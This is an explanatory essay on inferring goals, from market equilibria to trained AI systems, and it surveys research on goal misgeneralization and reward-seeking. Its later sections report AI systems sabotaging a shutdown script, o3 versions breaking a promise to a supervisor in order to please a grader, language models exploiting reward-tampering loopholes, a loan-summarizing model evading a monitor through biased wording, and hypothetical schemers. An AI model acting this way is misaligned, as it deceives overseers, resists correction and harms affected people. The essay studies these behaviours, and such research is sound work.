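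The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and the journey lasts an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. But anyone on the wide road could then save time by switching, so the split wouldn't last.

Average travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2. The drivers instead minimize

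Φ(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x),

which is lowest at x = 1. Mathematicians call Φ a potential function. Imagine that the drivers join the roads one after another and each writes down how long the journey takes at the moment she joins. Φ is the average of these figures, and it ignores the delay that later drivers cause to those who joined before them.

The traffic minimizes Φ because drivers choose the roads that save them time. With a finite number of drivers, when one driver changes roads, the corresponding sum changes by exactly as much as her travel time, so every switch that saves her time lowers the sum. Roughgarden proves that in any road network with very many drivers, where more traffic never makes a road faster, the traffic is in equilibrium if and only if it minimizes a function of this kind.

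If engineers cut the wide road's travel time to half an hour, average travel time becomes x² + (1 − x)/2, and Φ becomes x²/2 + (1 − x)/2.

| Time on the wide road | Share on the narrow road in equilibrium | Share that minimizes Φ | Share that minimizes average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After the improvement, every journey takes 30 minutes, although the average would be 26¼ minutes if only a quarter of the drivers used the narrow road. Assuming that the traffic is trying to keep journeys short would therefore give wrong predictions both before and after the change, whereas using Φ would give correct ones.

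Φ can fall while everyone's journey gets longer. In Braess's paradox, for example, two routes each have one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it. The traffic splits evenly, and each journey takes an hour and a half. A planner then adds a connection that takes no time to cross, so drivers can use both *x*-hour stretches and avoid the one-hour stretches. Everyone does so, and each journey now takes two hours, although Φ has fallen from 1.25 to 1.

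The claim that the traffic's goal is to minimize Φ isn't trivial, because we can calculate Φ from the roads before seeing what anyone does. But the drivers reduce Φ only when doing so happens to save one of them time. Suppose engineers could make the original narrow road faster when it is less than half full and no faster otherwise. This would reduce Φ, but since all the drivers use the road at once, it wouldn't save any of them time, and none of them would pay for it.

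A road authority could change what the traffic minimizes. If it charged a toll on the narrow road that drivers disliked as much as an extra half-hour of driving, drivers would compare x + 1/2 with 1 and split evenly between the two roads. The average travel time would then be as low as possible, which would be the authority's goal, though the drivers would still care only about their own time and money.

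### Agreements to act as one

A market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function if its preferences depend on how it reached its current state. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once tried to work out the utility function of the world's financial markets, which are very hard to get free money out of. A common argument holds that any system nobody can exploit must be maximizing some utility function. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he explained that this argument fails because it assumes that preferences don't depend on history.

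The apple lover and the bread lover show how past trades can matter. Suppose earlier deals had left the apple lover with all the bread and the bread lover with all the apples. The market would still contain 35 apples and 35 loaves. But if an apple cost 2 and a loaf cost 1, the two people together would want 29 apples and 47 loaves instead of 37 apples and 31 loaves. An outsider who knows only the totals can't predict which trades the market will accept, because that depends on who owns what.

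Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objected that sensible traders would change this arrangement. He persuaded Wentworth, who then explained the argument in a paper he co-wrote, *Why Not Subagents?* In its main example, John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both agree.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
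| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function for the pair fits this behaviour. If refusing to swap in either direction meant that two toppings were equally good, mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni. Mushroom would then be as good as pepperoni, which contradicts the preference they share.

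Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy instead, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni instead. If they keep using their vetoes, John can expect a utility of 1.5 and David 2. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, John can expect 2 and David 2.5. If the pepperoni offer were much more likely, this agreement would be bad for David, but they could fix that by randomly letting him keep his veto some of the time. Once they have signed such a contract, their joint choices fit a utility function.

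*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that a group of utility maximizers has an incentive to become a single utility maximizer. The post uses this to challenge economists who say that most markets have no representative agent. If they are right, they should be able to get rich by arranging the contracts that would create one. The post acknowledges that its argument isn't fully rigorous. For example, people who expect different offers may not find a contract that suits them all, and bargaining can break down.

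Pigou's drivers could agree to take turns on the wide road, which would cut everyone's average journey from 60 minutes to 45. But each driver could save half an hour by cheating on the days when it was her turn to take the wide road. Unless somebody enforced the agreement, they would all end up on the narrow road again. Soares's argument gives a good reason to expect contracts where they are cheap and enforceable, but it doesn't show that existing markets behave as if everyone had signed them.

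The utility function of a group with such contracts would also differ from that of Kirman's representative agent. The representative agent can prefer a situation that everyone dislikes, but the group would have only goals that its members had agreed to, and John and David would never sign a contract that made both of them worse off.

### When a market pushes back

Markets can look most like agents when somebody tries to control them. If a government caps the price of a good, people may queue for it, sellers may cut its quality, and buyers may make secret payments. The market can then seem determined to get round the cap.

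In Tubaro's market of five buyers and five sellers, three units change hands at a price between 5 and 6 when there is no cap. With a cap of 4, only the sellers whose costs are 1 and 3 are willing to sell, but the buyers who value a unit at 10, 8 and 6 all want one. The buyer who values it at 4 has nothing to gain. If sellers serve whoever has waited longest, and an hour of waiting is as bad as paying 1, the buyers will wait longer and longer until the one at 6 gives up, after about two hours. The other two each pay 4 and wait about two hours, so the full price is about 6, which is no lower than before the cap.

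Supply and demand balance again, as they would if balancing them were the market's goal. But if its goal were to maximize the total gain, nobody would queue. Giving the two units directly to the buyers who value them most would produce a gain of 18 − 4 = 14, and the queue wastes 4 of that. If buyers could secretly pay more than the cap, the third seller would return and the total gain would rise back to 15.

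A simple rule predicts both outcomes: buyers who can't offer more money will offer whatever else gets them the good. To distinguish this rule from a goal of balancing supply and demand, suppose officials chose the buyers by lottery and could prevent bribes and resale. Waiting or paying extra would no longer help anyone. The rule predicts that the shortage would continue, whereas the goal predicts that the market would end it some other way.

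Markets can appear to react to price controls without traders changing their strategies. In experiments with human traders, price limits affected trading even when the equilibrium price was within those limits. Researchers had attributed this to changes in strategy, but Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder found five of the seven known effects in markets of programs that trade at random and have no strategies to change.

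### Running the three tests

People most often say that markets seek the largest possible gain from trade. This goal does well on the prediction test in a double auction, even with random traders, but it fails for the queue and for Pigou's roads, where drivers waste time they could have saved. Balancing supply and demand does better for the queue but fails for the apple lover and the bread lover, whose market moves away from balance. A better description for all these cases is that each person takes the best option that the rules and other people's choices leave her. Unlike the best short description of natural selection, this one mentions goals, but they belong to the people in the market.

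The history test gives different answers for different candidate goals. Helping traders find most of the possible gains may be a function of a double auction's rules, and preventing panics may be the function of a trading halt. But nobody chose or kept a road network because its traffic minimizes Φ, so minimizing Φ fails the test even though it predicts the traffic exactly.

Markets respond quickly when costs or rules change because the people in them respond to changes in what they themselves gain or lose. This makes markets seem to do well on the intervention test, but a fairer version would make the present behaviour worse at achieving the supposed goal while leaving each person's best choice the same. Suppose fumes from the narrow road began to harm people who lived beside it. If the traffic's goal were the good of everyone in the area, some of it would move to the wide road. It would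 stay where it was, though, unless the drivers cared about the residents or somebody made them pay for the harm. Similarly, defectors in the evolutionary example took over even when this drove their population extinct.

A market can therefore be an optimizer in the loose sense without having any goal beyond those of its participants and the people who set its rules. The quantity it optimizes depends on those rules and may be one, like Φ, that nobody would choose. Groups with enforceable agreements are an exception. If oil producers sign a contract to hold their total output at a set level, and one producer's wells fail, the others may pump more to make up the difference. The group then adapts to reach a target written in the contract.

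## Inferring a product's goal from what it was selected for

The oil producers state their target in their contract, and engineers likewise write down the loss or reward they use to train a network. People often infer the network's goal from that record, concluding, for example, that a network trained to win at Go has the goal of winning at Go. Inferring "pursues X" from "selected for X" needs an argument, because a process that selects for X selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies X. Human evolution is the best-known case in which this inference seems to fail.

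### The argument from human evolution

1. Natural selection shaped human beings for inclusive fitness.
2. Human beings do not aim at inclusive fitness.
3. Training shapes a network for its objective in much the same way.
4. So a trained network may not aim at its training objective.

In 2022, Soares used this comparison to support a stronger conclusion. Human ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about fitness. People today can, but they still don't eat for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

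Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems at some point become capable far outside the conditions of their training but their good behaviour does not carry over. If developers used video games to train a system to let certain characters switch it off, Soares would expect its planning skills to work in the real world, but he would expect it not to let people switch it off there.

His reason, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because errors cause failures everywhere. He sees no comparable pressure pushing a system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted, and most goals give a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off. He grants that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee such problems and adjust their methods, but he doubts that current proposals are adequate.

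### Three replies

Some critics deny that natural selection shaped people for fitness at all. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths keeps all her pale ones and half her dark ones, and each moth she keeps leaves four offspring. Pale moths then have a fitness of 4 and dark moths a fitness of 2. If her preference reverses and she keeps all the dark moths and half the pale ones, the figures swap. It would be odd to say that she was breeding for fitness all along, since fitness only measures how strongly she favoured each colour.

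On this view, natural selection favoured hunger, sexual desire, affection for children and many other traits, and people still have them. Contraception changed less than it seems, because foragers limited their families long before it, sometimes by letting infants die. A network trained on one unchanging objective might even be more reliable than people, whose evolved desires compete with one another.

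This is a fair description of selection, but the original difficulty remains. A man could easily have a great many children by donating sperm, yet very few men try. The critics answer that selection couldn't have favoured an urge to use sperm banks because there were none in the past. That is true, but their answer implies that selection left people with drives that used to produce descendants and need not do so now. Old drives can also lead to entirely new behaviour. Blinking is much the same everywhere, but people who fear death have to work out how to avoid it, and that fear helped lead them to eradicate smallpox.

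We can also easily say what selection favoured once we know which drives people have. But someone training a mouse-like agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze needs to know beforehand whether training favours going to the cheese or going to the corner.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that most people don't consciously maximize fitness but denies that this was a failure of alignment. It estimates that humans have been over 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by copies of their genes. If intelligence usually led creatures to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by extinct intelligent species, but nobody has found any.

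Commenters on the post object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whatever happens to the total. By that standard, the defectors in the earlier example succeeded even when their population died out.

Whichever measure is right, a large population shows only that people's drives have led to many descendants so far, not that people aim at fitness. The post also relies on continuing selection to correct any drift, since the genes of people who wanted children would spread if too few people had them. A network whose parameters have stopped changing gets no such correction.

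*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the first three steps of the evolution argument. It says that evolution has no goals, but allows that the argument can be restated with a loss function in place of a goal. It also argues that people are more interested in fitness than the argument assumes, since most want there to be future people like themselves. Selection spreads traits rather than molecules, so an animal that made spare copies of its DNA in every cell would gain no fitness.

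Its most serious objection is to the comparison between evolution and training. Natural selection acts on genomes, and perhaps no genome could make adults care about something very abstract regardless of the environment they grew up in. Engineers, by contrast, adjust the network itself. We could learn more about training from evolution's failure to instill such a goal if engineers could choose only a network's layout and training settings.

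The post still accepts a weak form of the argument, that a selecting process can produce something whose goals are not to satisfy the process's criterion. None of the three replies refutes this, so we can't assume that something selected for X pursues X. But we can't infer from it how often or how much the two differ in trained networks, and Soares's prediction needs other support. One commenter makes the same point without appealing to evolution, arguing that we can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it, or therefore what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions.

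The post also argues that direct evidence about AI should now outweigh the analogy, much as casualty reports from a war are better evidence about that war than the average of past wars.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the first experiments designed to produce a difference between the goal an agent was trained for and the goal it pursued. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

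Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its reward specified. If the agent merely gets stuck, its abilities have failed to generalize.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. This doesn't show that it was often seeking the coin, since a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

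In training, an agent that reached the coin had also run right and reached the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to test whether their agent was heading for it. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "move right" predicted its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

The training method also used a critic, a part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. Two parts of the system, trained on the same reward, had learned different substitutes for it, and neither substitute was the coin.

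In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found further cases, including one in Gopher, a language model that learned the task from examples in its prompt. The table shows three experiments by Langosco and colleagues, then two by Shah and colleagues.

| Training or examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Agent went to the corner |
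| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Reward for visiting spheres in the right order, with an expert to follow | A partner that used the wrong order | Agent followed the partner and kept losing reward |
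| Ten sums, each with two unknown quantities | Sums with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2 | Model asked "What's 6?" before answering |

The agent with the misleading partner could observe its own reward falling. It would have scored about zero by standing still, so its skill at following the partner made the outcome worse. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

Sometimes training does contain the information needed to learn the right goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent got a reward for eating apples and a penalty when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on games of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It had received rewards for apples and never for shields,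 but preferring shields had reduced its reward very little in the short games. An agent trained on games of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

More varied training also helped the coin agent, whose behaviour improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. The maze agent's behaviour was harder to change. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A substitute goal can therefore persist even if it doesn't match the reward perfectly.

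*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour from levels where they call for the same behaviour. In two cheese-finding games, agents trained with every method scored well on levels where the goals agreed, whatever mixture of levels they had trained on. Those scores therefore couldn't be used to tell which agents would go for the cheese when the goals conflicted.

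### What reward does during training

The researchers in these experiments knew exactly what they had rewarded, and that didn't tell them what the agents would do. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that we should expect this because of how reward works. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each update replaces the network's parameters θ with

θ + αG∇ln π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, α is a step size, and G is the total reward that followed the action. The gradient ∇ln π(a|s) points in the direction that increases the action's probability fastest. Doubling G has the same effect on the update as doubling α, so reward controls how much training strengthens whatever the network just did. The formula doesn't require the network to observe, represent or want G.

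Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognize the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no habit of pressing the button. It may also foresee that doing so would train it to care about buttons instead of rubbish, which would be bad by its current standards.

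Turner concluded that trained agents do not, in general, seek reward. By his definition, an agent seeks reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Hard-coding unit-test answers instead of solving the problem doesn't meet this definition, because the system may only have found an unintended way to do the task as it interprets it.

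*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearly right for a program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the best one, because its designers made reward its objective. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, as the formula does.

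Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system wouldn't think about reward early in its training, so training couldn't strengthen such thoughts. But language models have already been trained on text about reward by the time they start reinforcement learning. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system whose main goal is to increase its reward signal.

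### Why others expect reward-seeking

According to *Physics of RL*, the simplest hypothesis is that reinforcement learning strengthens any pattern of thought that correlates with high reward. Turner could accept that, since the disagreement is about which patterns those will be.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour reward-seeking, the goal of working out what will earn reward and doing it. This goal is simple and applies in every task, unlike a habit such as picking up rubbish, which earns reward in only one. The same reasoning covers some closely related goals, such as wanting developers to keep the system in use.

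Redwood Research describes two other kinds of system that could do equally well in training. A schemer pursues reward only to gain influence that serves some further aim. A kludge has many narrower motives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Since all of these systems could score equally well, which one emerges depends on what else training favours. One argument against schemers is that they never need the reasoning that tells them when to stop pursuing reward during training, so they might lose it. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that reward-seekers or similar systems will emerge.

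### Language models and their graders

The reward was correct in all the games in the earlier table, but language models often train on flawed rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports tests of language models in four games with built-in loopholes, such as a misleading measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

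Learning to cheat doesn't show that a model seeks reward. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests may have acquired only that habit. If it seeks reward, its behaviour should change once it believes something else earns reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded task completion at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training documents rather than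 stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
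| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have broken more promises in the right-hand column, where the leadership wanted the task completed, and a model with a fixed attitude to promises would have behaved the same in both columns.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader against users and the leadership more often as training went on. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

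In a test on short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party models had been deliberately trained to please: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

Models trained to cheat on tests gave mixed results. One based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a model based on Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned the cheating less thoroughly, changed far less.

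These results are hard to explain if reinforcement learning gave o3 only habits for finishing tasks. They also count against Turner's view to some extent. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though that meant leaving the task unfinished. In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray note revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version answered 4. However, Højmark and colleagues hand-picked that example, and they warn that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. The results also don't show whether o3 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Some people who saw the model's reasoning at the end of this training thought it was just seeking reward on each task, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says "we can't tell what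 it is".

### From training history to candidate goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals, represented as utility functions, if both have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions. If the two differ substantially under other conditions, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one there. For example, a system trained only on correct labels might learn to predict the correct label or the label a human would give. The result does not establish how likely this is.

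An investigator can use the training history to list candidate goals. For the coin agent, the list would include reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. For a language model, it would include doing what users want, doing what developers want, finishing tasks and pleasing graders. The list should also include outcomes that only roughly matched the reward, as with the agents that used the corner of the maze, and outcomes that were merely means to it, as with the agents that hoarded keys. It should also include the possibility of a set of habits with no goal behind them.

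The selection history also rules out some candidate goals, such as avoiding coins, because a competent agent with that goal would have scored terribly in training. Choosing among the remaining candidates is harder. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that they achieve more often. Collecting keys is of the second kind, because an agent needs a key for every chest it opens. But the reward for reaching a yellow line gave no indication that colour would matter more to the agent than shape.

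The next step is to find situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions, such as a level with the coin in the middle. This is harder when one candidate is to please the grader, because a model that detects a test may do what it predicts the testers want. When Højmark and colleagues presented GPT-5.5 with a conflict between a grader and users, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred.

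## Testing a trained network by its behaviour

A network's training history leaves a list of candidate goals, and its behaviour can shorten that list. For a language model, an investigator can take these steps in order:

1. Find out whether the behaviour comes from an instruction in the prompt or from a disposition that training left behind.
2. Measure the model's abilities separately, so as not to mistake inability for indifference.
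3. Create situations in which the candidate goals call for different actions.
4. Change what the model's actions do, tell it about the change, and see whether it adapts.
5. Check whether the surviving goal predicts all this better than a short description without a goal.

The order matters because a model that does the wrong thing when two goals conflict may only have misread its instructions or been unable to do better.

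### What the prompt asked for

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models were told to work through a series of problems but also to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script instead of letting it interrupt their work, which looks like self-preservation. But when two other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, most of the resistance disappeared. The original instructions had conflicted, and the models had resolved the conflict differently on different runs.

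An investigator can reword, remove or reverse an instruction in the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the goal came from the prompt, and training produced a disposition to follow prompts. If the behaviour persists under many different prompts, the goal more likely came from training.

Role-play causes similar confusion. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. The model may then be playing a deceptive character without intending to make anyone believe anything false.

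### Ability and willingness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal in its prompt. They compare its performance with the best that a model with the same abilities could manage:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

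A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In the simplest task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model has to measure them with an instrument whose typical error is a tenth of the block's height. It can measure each block any number of times, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error.

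With five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm but averages 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give 0.6, which counts errors the model couldn't avoid as a lack of effort.

To estimate what each model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to work out the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations that added similar errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The other tasks require more abilities.

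| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing one |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and then build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
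| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the model sometimes received an irrelevant excerpt from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close enough to 1 that the difference may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

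Performance and goal-directedness often differed. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built about as well during the whole task as they did when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the others at the whole task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

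The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not nearly to the level it could have reached, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Long conversations can also impair a model, so the researchers tested for this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the full task, so length alone did not explain their weaker results on the full task.

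The method assumes that models use their full ability on the small tasks. A model that also falls short of its ability there will seem less able than it is, which raises its score. The method also tests only for the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity, so a low score for tower-building is a reason to test whether brevity is a goal. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the results are a poor guide to today's models.

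### Conflicts and changed effects

Once an investigator knows what a model can do, its choices between conflicting goals are evidence of which goal it pursues. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in a grid where an agent had to reach a certain square, and the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs.

Changing the effects of actions helps distinguish a strategy from a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation is more likely.

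The same paper describes a model that summarized loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The paper speculates that this was a reflex, because the training was so narrow.

An investigator could tell the model that the monitor now penalizes critical language but allows mentions of nationality. If the model was trying to get biased decisions past the monitor, it should change its method, whereas if it had only learned to describe applicants of these nationalities more critically, with no such goal, it should carry on as before. The test only works if the model believes the announcement, so the investigator should also check whether it relies on the new rule elsewhere,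 for instance when advising someone on how to write a summary.

### Behaviour that suits many goals

The steps above require a list of candidate goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to do without one. Any behaviour fits at least one reward function, so they ask how many it fits. They call a policy goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give rewards in only a few places.

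A robot in a house with two rooms, A and B, can stay where it is or switch rooms at each step, so it has four fixed policies: go to A and stay there, go to B and stay there, always stay put, and always switch. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. Always staying put and always switching are best only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which practically never happens.

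Xu and Rivera define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

G(π) = P(π | best policy for a random reward) / P(π | random policy).

For going to A and staying there, G is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. For always switching, it is 0.

Larger environments have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the probability P that a policy came from a reward function rather than being random. If both kinds of policy are equally common, G = P/(1 − P). They tried this in 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. Policies that seemed more goal-directed stayed put less often and reached more states.

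The researchers trained some versions of the language model Llama 2 on every word-fragment of the answers to maths problems, and others on just one fragment picked at random, as an analogy for a sparse reward. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could tell the versions apart, even on a different set of problems. But the classifier only detects the training method, and nothing suggests that learning from one fragment at a time gives a model more of a goal.

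Even in the two-room house, G doesn't identify which goal a robot has, and it can miss an unusual one. For example, G is 0 for a robot whose goal is to stay wherever it is.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

If a model has goals of its own, we might expect its choices between outcomes to be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes and looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Their method gives each outcome i a utility θᵢ and assumes that the model picks i over j if

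θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ,

where εᵢ and εⱼ are random noise. The utilities fitted larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable.

The basic result holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the preferences didn't predict how the models behaved on real tasks.

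Critics have also questioned whether the choices express preferences. A model that must choose which country's citizens to save has to name one even if it has no preference, and weak associations with the names may determine its choice. Graham and colleagues report that when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. In another study they cite, models that picked A over B often failed to pick an improved version of A over B.

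*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the inconsistencies are noise around a single ranking. If they are, and the noise is equally large for every outcome, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The choices of gpt-oss-20b in moral dilemmas broke this rule in ways that sampling noise didn't explain. A model with one ranking could also break the rule if it were much less certain about some outcomes than others, so the violations alone don't prove that the model has several rankings.

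*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found related problems when models estimated what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay £8 for one mug and £5 for another should be willing to pay £3 to swap the second for the first. The models' estimates didn't fit any single utility function. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results are weaker evidence about the models' own.

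Choices with consequences may be a better guide to how a model will act than questionnaires. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices among actions with uncertain outcomes predicted their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. So the utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues pass the prediction test for questions like those used to fit them, but an investigator shouldn't assume that they are goals the model will act on.

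### A steady wrong aim or noise

Fears about misaligned AI usually concern a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents might instead be a "hot mess", with behaviour that serves no consistent goal. He and others tested the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

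error = bias² + variance

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias, but if its answers are scattered, much of its error is variance. The researchers call variance as a share of total error *error-incoherence*.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even across repeated attempts at the same question, where accuracy hardly differed between longer and shorter attempts. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy questions but a somewhat larger one on the hardest, though that trend was noisy.

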